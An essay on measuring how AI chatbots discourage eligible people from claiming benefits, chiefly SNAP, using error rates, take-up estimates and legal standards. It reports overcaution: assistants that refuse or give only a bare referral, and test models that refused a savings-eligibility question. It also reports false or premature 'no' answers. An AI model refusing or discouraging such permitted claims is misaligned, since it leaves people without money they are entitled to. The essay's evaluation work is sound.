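# Measuring the harm when AI assistants put people off claiming what they are entitled to

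## Why people who are wrongly put off do not show up in the records

An entitlement is a payment, service, refund or right of appeal that a person can have under the rules if they claim it. Claiming matters because agencies mostly wait for people to come forward. Researchers call the share of eligible people who receive an entitlement its take-up, and the share who go without its non-take-up. Some people go without because they have never heard of the entitlement, others because they give up on the form or believe they earn too much to qualify.

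That last belief can now come from an AI assistant. People ask general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and chatbots run by agencies, about benefits. An assistant makes a discouragement error if it tells a person with a good claim that they don't qualify, and an omission error if it leaves out a benefit, deadline or exception that the person needed to know about. After either error, the person may never claim. When an eligibility worker (the agency employee who decides claims) wrongly refuses somebody, the application and refusal are on file, but there is no file for somebody who gave up after a chat with an assistant.

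Much of the evidence comes from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food benefit, formerly called food stamps. The federal government pays for the benefits, but states run the program, and in ten of them counties or districts do, so income limits, work requirements and renewal dates vary by place. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), a test of AI models on SNAP questions, puts the program at roughly $95 billion and over 37 million recipients in fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). That works out to about $214 a month per recipient.

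The dollar figure is consistent with data from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026), which oversees SNAP. USDA equates 10.62% of the year's benefits with $10.1 billion, which implies a total of $95 billion. The headcount is less certain. Vals AI calls the 37 million "families" but almost certainly means people, since *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) gives nearly 40 million people for 2020. With 40 million recipients, the average benefit would be $198 a month, so "around $200 a month" is about as precise as these figures allow.

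### From question to payment

A claim passes through five stages, and the agency's records thin out quickly towards the start.

| Stage | What happens | What the agency has on file |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Someone loses hours at work and wonders whether help exists | Nothing |
| Asking | They try a friend, a phone line, a search engine or a chatbot | A call or chat log if the agency runs the service, otherwise nothing |
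| Applying | They send a form and proofs, and attend an interview | The application and its date |
| Decision | An eligibility worker approves or refuses, and sends a notice | The outcome, the reason and the notice |
| Payment | The household receives money each month | The amount, and any later change or termination |

The published statistics start at the third row. *SNAP State Fiscal Year Totals 2025*, from Louisiana's social services department (DCFS), lists 36,868 SNAP applications received in July 2025, 20,915 certified and 16,826 rejected. The decisions outnumber the applications, presumably because some concerned earlier months. The document has no column for people who thought about applying but didn't.

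Other programs work similarly. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, describe the process for unemployment insurance. A worker files a claim, an adjudicator checks past earnings and why the job ended, the employer may dispute the account, and either side can appeal to a judge. Federal and state quality teams then audit a random sample every quarter, which they can draw only from claims that have been decided.

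### What the official measures cover

The SNAP statistic with the most money at stake is the payment error rate, the combined share of benefit dollars that states overpay or underpay. *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* (Bergh and Rosenbaum, 2026) splits the fiscal 2025 rate of 10.62% into 9.28% overpaid and 1.33% underpaid. Reviewers find these errors by checking households that already receive SNAP. *What to Know About the SNAP PER* (2026), a guide from APHSA, the state agencies' association, lists application denials among the things the rate does not measure. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger advocacy group, says that a state that refused every applicant would have a payment error rate of zero.

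Refusals have a separate review. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* explains how it works. Reviewers take cases in which a state denied, terminated or suspended a household's benefits and ask four questions:

- Was the decision accurate?
- Did the state follow the right procedures?
- Was the notice to the household accurate and clear?
- Did the decision and the notice come on time?

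A case counts as an error if it has a fault on any of the four, and the share of such cases is the case and procedural error rate (CAPER). The rate was 23% in fiscal 2016, 45% in fiscal 2023 and 43.81% in fiscal 2024, the latest available when FRAC wrote in June 2026. State figures in USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) range from 7.07% in South Dakota to 82.30% in Georgia.

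Those numbers are easy to misread. Magesh and colleagues, for example, write that 44% of SNAP denials "are incorrect". Their 2023 reference is to the USDA page on CAPER. An earlier edition of that USDA Food and Nutrition Service page gave 44% for fiscal 2022, and the agency's state-by-state list gives the exact national figure, 44.12%. The number is real, but they describe it incorrectly. The rate covers terminations and suspensions as well as denials. Since fiscal 2012 it has counted late decisions, unclear letters and skipped procedures as well as wrong decisions (USDA Food and Nutrition Service, *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*, 2024).

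In fiscal 2023, the overall error rate was 44.5%, but reviewers found the decision itself inaccurate in only 17% of cases and "insufficient" in another 2%. Problems with notices were more common. Reviewers found that 18% were inaccurate and 15% were not specific, clear or understandable, and in 7% of cases the state sent no notice. USDA's breakdown does not report how many households in the 17% would have qualified, so even that figure does not exactly measure how many eligible people were turned away.

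Ho and colleagues, all four of whom also worked on the Magesh paper, worded it better a year earlier when they wrote that states adjudicated nearly half of food assistance denials "improperly or without adequate notice". FRAC makes a different mistake. It writes that in the 14 states with a rate above 50%, more than half of eligible applicants and participants wrongly lost out. But the denominator includes only refusals, terminations and suspensions, so it leaves out eligible households that the state approves and keeps on the rolls. Suppose a state approves 900 eligible households and refuses 100 others. If reviewers fault 50 of those refusals, the CAPER is 50%. Even if those 50 households were all eligible and the other 50 were not, the state would have wrongly refused 50 of 950 eligible households, or about 5%.

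I'd be fussy about this for a practical reason.

 An evaluator who took 44% as the human error rate would forgive a chatbot a great deal.

Even a perfect review of refusals would start too late in the process to catch everyone who was wrongly put off. FRAC points out that when an applicant can't reach a caseworker for the interview, the state records a proper denial for "failure to complete interview". People who never applied are even harder to find, because they have no refusal to review. According to the New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report*, USDA evaluates the state on three measures, payment accuracy, the Case and Procedural Error Rate (CAPER) and how fast it handles applications, all of which cover only people who applied.

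Appeals have the same gap, since a person needs a decision to appeal against. Lawsuits mostly have it too. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* describes how the lawyer Kevin De Liban successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that set home-care benefits under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. De Liban says the algorithm cut the hours of thousands of residents. Those people already had care and could see it shrink. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that they earn too much for food benefits and they believe it, they don't see any loss and are unlikely to complain about a conversation that felt helpful.

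Agencies also have a financial reason to pay more attention to payment errors than to wrongful denials. From October 2027, under the budget law of July 2025, most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more must pay 5% to 15% of benefit costs. Bergh and Rosenbaum estimate that this will cost states roughly $9 billion in fiscal 2028, and note that wrongful denials carry no comparable penalty. A high CAPER can oblige a state to write a corrective action plan, according to FRAC, but in 2018 Congress abolished the bonuses for good performance.

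### How the approval rate can rise while people lose out

In an invented example, 1,000 people are eligible for a benefit. In an ordinary year, 600 of them apply and the agency pays 540. It refuses the other 60 even though they are eligible, perhaps because of a missed interview or a missing payslip. Then people start using an AI assistant, which wrongly puts 120 of the 600 off applying.

| | Before the assistant | After the assistant |
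|---|---|---|
| Eligible people | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applications | 600 | 480 |
| Refusals | 60 | 24 |
| People paid | 540 | 456 |
| Approval rate | 90% | 95% |
| Take-up | 54% | 45.6% |

Nearly all of the agency's figures look better. It has fewer applications to process, fewer refusals that could be appealed, and a higher approval rate. But 84 people have each lost a benefit of $214 a month that they would otherwise have received, or about $18,000 a month in total. Take-up is the only rate in the table that shows this loss, and the agency can't calculate it from its own files because it doesn't know about the 1,000 people.

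The approval rate rises here because the people the assistant put off were less likely to be approved than applicants overall. The agency would have paid 84 of the 120, or 70%, against 90% of all applicants. In general, suppose that *A* people apply and *P* are paid before the assistant arrives, and that the assistant then puts off *D* people, *L* of whom the agency would have paid. The approval rate goes from *P*/*A* to (*P* − *L*)/(*A* − *D*), and it rises whenever *L*/*D* is smaller than *P*/*A*. If the 120 had been typical applicants, 108 of them would have lost money and the rate would have stayed at 90%. If the agency would have paid all 120, the rate would have fallen to 87.5%. So for a given number of people put off, the approval rate is lower when more of them lose money, but a substantial loss can coincide with a rise, a fall or no change in the rate.

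We can only guess which case is most likely in practice. People with irregular earnings or complicated households seem more likely than others to get a wrong answer and to struggle with the paperwork, which would make a rise in the approval rate more likely. But an assistant that correctly told ineligible people not to apply would also raise the approval rate, so the rate alone can't show whether the people put off were eligible.

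The fall from 540 payments to 456 is visible, but it could have many causes. Bergh and Rosenbaum report that SNAP participation dropped by more than 4.5 million people after the 2025 law, as states put its cuts into effect and some made access harder. An assistant's effect could go unnoticed in a change that large. Louisiana's July 2025 sheet shows a smaller version of the pattern in the invented example, with applications down 7.97% and certifications up 13.63%. The sheet doesn't show the cause, and there is no reason to blame a chatbot.

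### How AI assistants came to give this advice

Agencies turned to chatbots largely because they could not keep up with phone calls. Ho and colleagues describe three waves of AI in state benefits offices: fraud detection, then chatbots, then tools that help adjudicators decide claims. The pandemic sped up all three. Unemployment agencies faced up to 33 times their normal number of claims. One state estimated that it needed at least three times its staff, but increased its staff by 42% between 2020 and 2021.

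The newer tools come closer to telling people whether they qualify. Axios reported in June 2026 that some states were rolling out chatbots to answer Medicaid eligibility questions, and that Florida lawmakers had included an AI system for checking SNAP eligibility in the state's 2027 budget. New Hampshire was working with Google's Gemini on taking in unemployment claims. Amanda Renteria, head of the civic technology group Code for America, advised states to try such tools in small counties first and to watch for sharp drops in eligibility. Her approach is sensible for a system that decides claims, but it would help less with one that gives advice, because in the example above the share of applicants found eligible goes up.

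General chatbots began answering the same questions without any agency choosing them. Vals AI notes that waits on state phone lines routinely exceed an hour, and that Google now builds Gemini into its search results, so people can get an AI answer without seeking one. The company also writes that SNAP clients are "already turning to ChatGPT, Claude" and other public models, which would be worrying because the best score on its test was about 77% in October 2026. It gives no survey or count to support the claim. Axios likewise names the states' projects without saying how many people use them.

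Not knowing how many people asked is a serious gap in the evidence, because an error rate alone can't show how many people were given wrong answers. An agency's staff could at least count the conversations with its own chatbot. But OpenAI and Anthropic hold the logs for ChatGPT and Claude, and the benefits agency has no record that the person asked.

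## Deciding what counts as a discouraging answer

An evaluator reading chat logs needs rules for which answers to count as errors. "You don't qualify" is clearly an error if the person does qualify. Harder cases include "you probably don't qualify", "ask your state agency", and an accurate answer about one benefit that leaves out another. Two evaluators who classify these differently could report very different error rates from the same logs.

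### Six types of error

The conversations in this table are fictional, but they turn on real rules.

| Type | Question | Answer | The problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| False "no" | "I lost my job and have $10,000 saved. Can I get SNAP in California?" | "No, your savings are too high." | Most Californians face no savings limit |
| Overstated requirement | "I can't find my payslips. Can I still apply today?" | "You need your documents and an interview first." | A name, address and signature are enough to file |
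| Premature "no" | "I have $10,000 saved. Can I get SNAP?" | "No, that's over the limit." | The answer depends on the state |
| Refusal or bare referral | "Do you think I'd get SNAP?" | "Only your state agency can decide that." | The person learns neither their chances nor how to apply |
| Silence about another entitlement | "How do I apply for disability payments?" | A correct account of those payments | The person could also get SNAP |
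| Silence about a deadline, exception or appeal | "I have no income and $40. How long does SNAP take?" | "Usually 30 days." | People in urgent need can get it within seven days |

A false "no", a premature "no" and an overstated requirement are discouragement errors if the person had a worthwhile claim. Both kinds of silence are omission errors. A bare refusal is also an omission error, unless the assistant gives a false reason for it. One answer can contain several errors, so an evaluator should record each one but count the person only once.

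The savings example comes from *Building a SNAP LLM eval*, a small test by Propel, which makes an app for SNAP recipients. Propel described someone with $10,000 in the bank and no income for two months, and let the models answer only "yes", "no" or "refuse". The right answer is "no" in Texas, where every applicant faces a savings limit, and "yes" in California. OpenAI's models all got the California question wrong or refused to answer it, while Anthropic's and Google's got it right. The models tested (o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and their contemporaries) are now out of date, but the pair of questions is still useful because the same finances lead to opposite answers.

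If the person doesn't name a state, a flat "no" is a guess. The guess is right for someone in Texas, so only someone in California suffers a discouragement error. An evaluator should still record the premature "no" in both cases, because otherwise the assistant gets credit for a lucky guess.

In Vals AI's test, models without web search met 28.2% of the experts' criteria when they could reply only once, and 52.7% when the conversation could continue. Some of that gain may come from the simulated client's questions rather than from the assistant asking better ones. In the sample conversation that Vals AI published, the client replies with a list of follow-up questions, but a real person who has just read "no" may end the conversation.

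Overstated requirements are often half true. According to FRAC's *SNAP Access* (2026), people subject to SNAP's time limit can meet the work rule with 80 hours a month of work, a work program or a mix of the two, but also through workfare (work in return for benefits) or an exemption. "You have to work 80 hours a month" therefore exaggerates the requirement and omits the exceptions. Answers about missing paperwork can also be half true. Applicants do have to prove some facts eventually, but USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP State Interview Toolkit* (2025) lists helping them obtain that proof among the interviewer's duties.

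Refusals are harder to judge because only the agency can decide a case. Propel gives the hypothetical example of a literal-minded model that refuses to answer for that reason. But the federal rule that reserves interviews and decisions for agency staff, with a few exceptions, also encourages using volunteers for outreach, prescreening and help with applications. An assistant can likewise give someone a likely answer without claiming to decide the case. "It depends" is not always an evasion either. It was the best of three options for Propel's question about when a SNAP recipient should report income from a new job. A good assistant then asks about whatever the answer depends on, or at least tells the person how to file in the meantime.

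Official practice gives some idea of what an adviser should mention without being asked, and so of which omissions to count. According to the Social Security Administration (2024), its staff must ask people who apply for Supplemental Security Income (SSI, a cash benefit for disabled and older people with little money) about SNAP, which provides food benefits. If everyone in the household is on SSI or applying for it, staff must usually offer them the chance to apply for SNAP. An assistant that explains SSI perfectly but never mentions food benefits falls short of this standard.

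The "30 days" answer comes from ACLU of Mississippi's *Know Your Rights SNAP* (2025), which describes a mother with no income, less than $50 and no food for her children. A caseworker tells her that an application usually takes 30 days. That may well be true of most applications, but the answer is still an omission error because she had a right to be screened for the seven-day service. The leaflet also says that people have 90 days to request a hearing after a refusal, which someone may need to know but not think to ask about.

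*SNAP State Level Program Access Review Guide* (Balbes, Brathwaite and colleagues, 2012) gives federal reviewers a script for testing how human staff answer questions about benefits. An anonymous caller asks a state call center how long SNAP takes. If the answer is more than seven days, the caller asks whether benefits could come sooner and, if pressed, mentions having no income and about $50. The reviewer marks separately whether the staff member answered correctly and whether they volunteered information. Evaluators of AI assistants should also score these separately, since an assistant can do well on one and badly on the other.

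Discouraging answers are sometimes correct. An assistant should tell the Texan with $10,000 that they don't qualify, and ideally also tell them the savings limit, because someone with no income will soon have less than $10,000 and may then qualify. An evaluator who counted every "no" as harmful would give a perfect score to an assistant that told everybody to apply.

### When is it worth applying?

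The Texan is an easy case because the chance of success is close to zero. Often the assistant knows only part of someone's situation and the result could go either way. Let *p* be the chance that an application succeeds, *V* the value of the benefit, and *C* the cost of applying in time, travel and bother, which the person pays whatever the outcome. On average, applying brings in *pV* and costs *C*, so it is worth doing when

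*pV* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*V*.

Nine months of SNAP at the average $214 a month comes to $1,926. If applying costs $100, the threshold is 100/1,926, or about 5%.

For someone with a 30% chance of qualifying, "You probably don't qualify" is accurate, since the agency would refuse seven in ten people in that position. But it is bad advice, because applying is worth $578 to them on average and costs $100. If 100 such people don't apply, 30 of them lose $1,926 each and all 100 save $100, leaving the group $47,780 worse off. An evaluator who checks only whether the prediction was accurate will pass this answer. Evaluators should count it as a discouragement error if the assistant offers it as a reason not to apply. "You have maybe a one-in-three chance, and it's worth trying" contains the same prediction and leads to a better decision.

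The right threshold depends on the benefit. At $25 a month for nine months, the total is $225 and the threshold rises to 44%, so the person with a 30% chance would do better not to apply. The threshold would be lower for the first step of a SNAP claim, because $100 probably overstates the cost of providing a name, an address and a signature. Somebody can file in a few minutes and decide later whether the interview is worth the effort.

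Asking a question takes little effort. If the person's state or rent would settle whether they qualify, the assistant should ask about it before giving any odds.

### Objections to a low threshold

A 5% threshold means encouraging many applications that will fail. When an application has exactly a 5% chance of success, the agency would refuse 19 out of 20 like it. There are three reasonable objections to this, and each raises the threshold by adding a drawback to the calculation.

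The first is agency workload. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) acknowledges that states have workload and staffing problems. Hopeless applications slow down everyone else's. If each one costs the agency and the people in the queue an amount *W*, the threshold becomes (*C* + *W*)/*V*. It is debatable whether an adviser should count *W* at all, since a tax adviser doesn't tell clients to skip a refund to spare the tax office work. Even if *W* counts in full, a 30% chance is still worth taking unless *W* exceeds $478 per application.

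An agency may also pay an ineligible applicant by mistake and later demand the overpayment back, and federal rules allow it to pass the debt to private collectors. The repayment cancels out the money the person received, so the remaining harm is the hardship of repaying money already spent on food. *R* is this hardship averaged over all ineligible applicants, most of whom will never get an overpayment.

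False hope also has a cost, *H*. Somebody who expects SNAP may put off going to a food bank, and a refusal is unpleasant. Only people who turn out to be ineligible bear *R* and *H*, so applying is worthwhile when *pV* − (1 − *p*)(*R* + *H*) > *C* + *W*. Rearranged, the threshold is

*p* > (*C* + *W* + *R* + *H*)/(*V* + *R* + *H*).

Here is what that does to the SNAP example, with invented figures for the extra costs.

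| Costs included | Amount | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's own cost only | *C* = $100 | 5% |
| Plus agency workload | *W* = $150 | 13% |
| Plus repayment hardship instead | *R* = $200 (a 20% risk of $1,000) | 14% |
| Plus false hope instead | *H* = $100 | 10% |
| All of them together | $550 | 25% |

These are fairly generous allowances for the objections, and the person with a 30% chance should still apply. With a smaller benefit or a harsher repayment system, the objections could easily outweigh the expected gain from applying. An evaluator should therefore publish the costs used to set the threshold and show how many answers change category when those costs change.

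An assistant can also reduce some of these harms by giving people realistic odds and warning them to report their income accurately. Someone who hears "30%" has less false hope than someone who hears "you should get it", and someone who reports their income accurately is less likely to be overpaid. The warning itself must be accurate too. SNAP application forms must state that applicants may face prosecution for *knowingly* giving incorrect information, so an assistant that leaves out "knowingly" overstates the risk of applying.

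### How much can an answer leave out?

If evaluators penalize every missing exception, they encourage very long answers, which a tired person on a phone won't read.

Vals AI's sample conversation is an example. The user asks how long leftover SNAP benefits stay on a card in Missouri after eligibility ends. The first reply runs to roughly 800 words before its list of sources, and includes a table of two federal options, a note about households in which everyone has died, and a warning about summer benefits for children. The useful advice, to spend the money within nine months of each deposit, comes near the top, but the reply is long for a question that could be answered in one sentence.

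Vals AI's scoring probably encourages longer answers a little. Its experts wrote 2,931 criteria for 459 questions, or just over six each, and a model's score is the share it meets, so a longer answer has more chances to score. But Vals AI found that models with longer output did not reliably score higher. MiniMax-M3 came within about four points of Claude Opus 4.8, the leader in the June study, with about half the output.

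People who design application forms have faced the same problem. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service advises states to cut their online applications down to what helps people apply, and to let them submit at any point. Propel suggests writing at a sixth-grade reading level and giving readers a clear action to take.

A rough calculation can show which details to include. Readers with the 30% chance each gain $478 on average by applying. If an extra paragraph makes 2% of them give up before they reach the advice to apply, it costs them about $10 per reader. If the paragraph describes an exception that gets one reader in 50 an extra month of SNAP, it is worth about $4 per reader and should be cut. If the exception helps one reader in ten, the paragraph is worth about $21 per reader and should stay. The 2% is a guess, but an evaluator could measure it by showing people both versions and asking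 what they would do next.

For coding, this means listing the facts each person needs before the test. Somebody with $40 and no income needs to know about the seven-day service, and somebody with a refusal letter needs to know about the 90-day appeal limit. Neither fact is essential for a student who is wondering whether SNAP exists. An assistant can cover more without making the answer hard to find if it puts the action before the exceptions, or asks a question to rule some exceptions out. Advice after a refusal deserves particular attention because questions about denials had the lowest average score of any topic in Vals AI's test (41.2%), although there were only three of them.

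### Two laws against discouragement

The idea that putting someone off can be a wrong in itself, even if they never apply, already exists in US law.

The federal SNAP regulation in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its rules, gives every household the right to file on the day it contacts the office. The household doesn't need an interview first and can leave everything on the application blank except the name, address and signature. The agency can't add requirements. States may offer screening tools, but nobody has to pass one before filing. Benefits run from the application date, so a person whom an assistant sends away for a month to collect documents loses about $214, even if the agency later approves the claim.

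The agency also "shall encourage" households to file an application that same day if they ask about SNAP or mention worries that suggest they are short of food. *Application*, a page of the Connecticut Department of Social Services' staff manual, gives workers the same instruction. Advice about one program can also put people off another, so if an agency tries to discourage a household from applying for cash assistance, the regulation requires it to make clear that its drawbacks don't apply to SNAP.

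The duty to encourage same-day filing may not cover chatbots, because it mentions contact "in person or by telephone", which doesn't obviously include a chat window. USDA's 2025 memo on automation lists chatbots in Kentucky and Ohio and requires such tools to follow existing SNAP law. Ohio's chatbot answers general questions about eligibility. States that want to use other kinds of AI need approval and must explain how it will affect access to the program. All of these duties fall on state agencies, so OpenAI has no duty under the SNAP regulation to encourage a ChatGPT user to file. The rule can still serve as a standard for measuring general chatbots, but it has no legal force over them.

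The other law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, bans lenders from discriminating against credit applicants. This left a loophole, because a lender could scare people off before they applied. The Federal Reserve closed it in 1975 with Regulation B, which implements the act. Until 2026, Regulation B banned statements that "would discourage on a prohibited basis a reasonable person" from applying. The prohibited bases include race, sex, age and income from public assistance. One official example of such a statement is telling a retired person not to bother applying.

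The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes the rule, proposed narrowing it in November 2025 and finalized the change in April 2026. Under CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a statement breaks the rule only if the lender knows, or should know, that it would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected characteristic. The ban now covers only words and images, so a decision about where to open branches no longer counts. Encouraging one group while saying nothing to another doesn't count either. The rule's examples still include the retired person.

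The CFPB argued that the old rule had chilled lenders' speech and business decisions. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), from the consumer law group NCLC, argues that the new rule substantially weakens protection. The law blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the change took effect on July 21, 2026. Fair housing groups and two companies had sued in May but did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and written arguments run until January 2027. The new rule still protects people who haven't applied yet, which an earlier Consumer Finance Monitor post, *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026), describes as interesting because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself mentions only "applicants".

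The older wording of Regulation B is a good model for coding chatbot answers, although the regulation doesn't cover benefits advice and bans only discriminatory discouragement. An evaluator can ask whether an answer would put off a reasonable person with a worthwhile claim, without proving that a particular person gave up or that the developer knew the answer was wrong. The 2026 wording is a worse fit, because a false "no" harms the person just as much even if nobody knew it was false. Neither version would help much with omission errors, since both concern what a lender communicates. The SNAP regulation is a better guide for those errors, because it requires agencies to tell people things they haven't asked about.

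## Estimating how many eligible people do not claim

In the invented example of 1,000 eligible people, take-up was the only rate that showed the loss, and the agency had no way to calculate it. Governments and research institutes do estimate take-up for real programs. Agencies know how many people they pay, but nobody has a list of everyone eligible, because eligibility depends on people's current income, savings, rent and household.

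Take-up can also be measured as the share of available benefit money that people claim. *Income-related benefits* (2025), from the UK Department for Work and Pensions, covers both measures. The share of money claimed is usually higher than the share of people claiming, because people with more to gain are more likely to claim. In *A Safety Net with 100 Percent Participation*, Giannarelli, Minton and colleagues (2023) estimate that 56% of families eligible for SNAP received it in 2022, but that 71% of the available benefit money was paid out.

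### Three ways to count eligible people

Most estimates start with a household survey. Interviewers ask a sample of people about their income, family and benefits, and researchers scale up the answers to the whole population. But many people don't mention benefits they receive, so they look like non-claimants. Equitable Growth's *Streamlining applications to social programs unlocks more support for the U.S. families*, which draws on linked government records from Virginia, estimates that surveys miss 30% to 60% of households receiving both nutrition assistance and Medicaid. Surveys of private households also leave out people in nursing homes and homeless people.

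Survey respondents often don't know whether they are eligible, so researchers work it out with a tax-benefit simulation, a computer model that applies a program's rules to each household. Vigil and Rahimi (2024), in *Trends in Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Participation Rates*, do this for USDA, using the Current Population Survey. The survey doesn't record everything the rules depend on, so they estimate some people's citizenship status, savings and income after deductions. The survey also records income for the previous calendar year, while SNAP's income limits are monthly, so it is easy to misjudge the eligibility of someone who earned well until October and nothing afterwards.

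Linked administrative records help with part of this. DWP matches survey respondents to its own payment records, which show who receives a benefit regardless of what they told the interviewer. But the records don't show whether a non-recipient is eligible, so DWP still has to judge that from survey answers. Researchers can also link the files of two programs. Equitable Growth reports that more than half of Virginia adults on Medicaid were not enrolled in SNAP, although their income and assets suggested that they qualified. This method doesn't need a survey, but it misses everyone who is in neither program, including some who have asked only a chatbot about benefits.

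For some benefits, no method is yet good enough to estimate take-up. DWP can't currently estimate it for Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The Scottish Government's *Take-up Rates of Scottish Benefits* (2025) gives no rate for Adult Disability Payment, partly because the eligible population is hard to estimate.

### What a 1% mistake does to the rate

Suppose an area has 10,000 households, of which 1,000 are eligible for a benefit and 800 receive it, so true non-take-up is 20%. The table shows the rate a researcher would report after making each mistake on its own.

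| Mistake | Eligible households counted | Recipients counted | Non-take-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 800 | 20% |
| The model classes 1% of ineligible households as eligible | 1,090 | 800 | 26.6% |
| The model misses 5% of eligible households | 950 | 800 | 15.8% |
| 10% of recipients don't report the benefit | 1,000 | 720 | 28% |

The 1% mistake matters so much because ineligible households outnumber eligible ones nine to one. It adds 90 households, and they all look like eligible people who didn't claim. If *N* households are eligible, *R* receive the benefit and the model wrongly adds *F*, measured non-take-up is

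(*N* − *R* + *F*)/(*N* + *F*).

The distortion is proportionally larger for benefits that most eligible people claim. If 950 of the 1,000 households received the benefit, true non-take-up would be 5%, but the same 90 households would raise the estimate to 12.8%. Linking records would correct the last row of the table, but not the error caused by those 90 households.

These problems are visible in real estimates. Vigil and Rahimi take the number of recipients from agency records and the number of eligible people from the survey, and for some groups, including children, they find more recipients than eligible people. Their estimate of the benefits SNAP paid also exceeds their estimate of what it would have paid if every eligible household had taken part. They attribute this to differences between the two data sources and don't print rates above 100%.

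### Published rates for six benefits

Vigil and Rahimi estimate that 88% of eligible people received SNAP in fiscal 2022, or 33.6 million out of 38.3 million, which leaves about 4.7 million who did not. The Center Square, a news service, reports that the Urban Institute, a research organization, puts the rate for 2023 much lower, at 57% of 69.1 million eligible people, which leaves 29.4 million without SNAP.

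The two estimates use similar numbers of SNAP recipients once the 5.6 million who qualified only under broader state rules, whom Vigil and Rahimi leave out, are added back. That gives 39.2 million, compared with the 39.7 million implied by the Urban Institute's figures. The estimates differ almost entirely in whom they count as eligible. USDA's rate uses the federal income and savings limits. The Urban Institute's model, at least in the 2022 version that Giannarelli and colleagues describe, also counts people who qualify because their state has chosen higher limits. In some states the income limit is twice the poverty line.

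Together, the figures imply that only about 18% of the extra 31 million people receive SNAP. The share could be low because many of them would get very little, or because the model classes too many people as eligible. The 18% is very rough because the figures come from different years and surveys.

Discouragement errors should be measured against state rules. The Californian in Propel's test, who has $10,000 in savings, is eligible only because California has dropped the savings limit. USDA's figure of 38.3 million excludes people in that position, so a chatbot could discourage all of them from claiming without changing the 88%.

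In Britain, the best-known figures are for Pension Credit, which tops up the incomes of poorer pensioners. Credit Connect's *Up to £2.5bn Pension Credit goes unclaimed by 950,000 eligible families* (2025) reports DWP's estimate that 62% of those entitled received it in the year to March 2024, down from 65% a year earlier. IFA Magazine's *Call for stronger pension awareness as almost a million retirees miss out* gives the same £2.5 billion total but only 910,000 families, with an average loss of about £2,600 a year. Dividing the total by the average gives roughly 960,000 families, so the higher count looks right. A ministerial answer of November 30, 2026, in UK Parliament's *Pensioners* (2026), refers to a newer edition of DWP's estimates, for the year ending 2025.

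US workers on low pay claim the earned income tax credit (EITC) through their tax return. Code for America's *What Happens When People Feel Ownership Over Their Benefits* says that about 20% of eligible people don't claim it, leaving $7.3 billion "on the table every year". That annual figure is probably the one for 2014, because Rockefeller Foundation's *Modernizing Access to the Safety Net* (2021) lists 5 million eligible people, or 21%, without the credit that year, at an average of $1,460 each, which comes to exactly $7.3 billion. Macartney and Ghertner's *Participation in the U.S. Social Safety Net* (2021) puts EITC participation in 2018 at over 75%, which is compatible with the 2014 estimate.

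*Take-up of Social Benefits* (Castell, Gurgand and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2012 study of the Revenu de solidarité active (RSA), France's minimum income benefit. The study found that 36% of people eligible for the out-of-work part didn't claim it, and 68% of those eligible for the part that topped up low wages didn't claim that.

The table also includes SSI and WIC, which provides food to pregnant women, new mothers and children under five. The WIC figure comes from USDA's *National and State Level Estimates of WIC Eligibility and Program Reach*.

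| Benefit | Period | Take-up | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP, federal rules | Fiscal 2022 | 88% | Vigil and Rahimi |
| SNAP, including state rules | 2023 | 57% | Urban Institute, in The Center Square |
| SSI | 2022 | 61% | Giannarelli and colleagues |
| WIC | 2022 | 53.5% | USDA |
| Pension Credit | Year to March 2024 | 62% | DWP, in Credit Connect |
| EITC | 2014 | 79% | Rockefeller Foundation |
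| RSA, out of work | 2012 study | 64% | Castell and colleagues |
| RSA, in work | 2012 study | 32% | Castell and colleagues |

Ranking the programs from this table would be a mistake, because the two SNAP rows differ by 31 points, which is about as large as any difference between the American programs.

### Where the $228 billion comes from

People who build AI tools for benefits often begin by citing a very large estimate of unclaimed money. Chen, Esposito and colleagues write in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that over $228 billion in US benefits goes unclaimed each year. They work with Nava PBC, a company that builds technology for public agencies, and they give no source for the figure in their summary. Elsewhere, Nava quotes Genevieve Gaudet, the director of its research arm, as putting the figure at $227 billion.

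That number matches Giannarelli and colleagues' study. They simulated seven US programs to estimate how much more families would have received in 2022 if every program had had enough money and every eligible family had taken part. They added the programs in stages.

| Programs with full participation | Extra benefits per year |
|---|---|
| SSI and SNAP | $63 billion |
| Adding WIC, cash assistance, child care and energy aid | $57 billion |
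| Adding housing assistance | $107 billion |
| **Total** | **$227 billion** |

The total is less than $266 billion, the sum of the gaps in each program, because the programs interact. For example, someone who starts receiving SSI has more income and so gets less SNAP.

Nearly half of the $227 billion is housing assistance, which the government doesn't fund for everyone eligible, so it is wrong to call the whole sum "unclaimed". A family can apply correctly for a housing voucher and still not get one. Gaudet blames a lack of information and the burden of applying, but Route Fifty's *What if we had fully funded safety net programs?* (2023), a news report on the study, gives insufficient federal funding as the major reason.

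Of the seven programs, only SSI and SNAP guarantee money to every eligible person who applies. The $63 billion unclaimed from these two, 28% of the total, is therefore a better estimate of what people could get by claiming. Congress also aims to fund WIC fully, and including it would add about $3 billion. The study leaves out tax credits and Medicaid, so the figure for all US entitlements could be higher.

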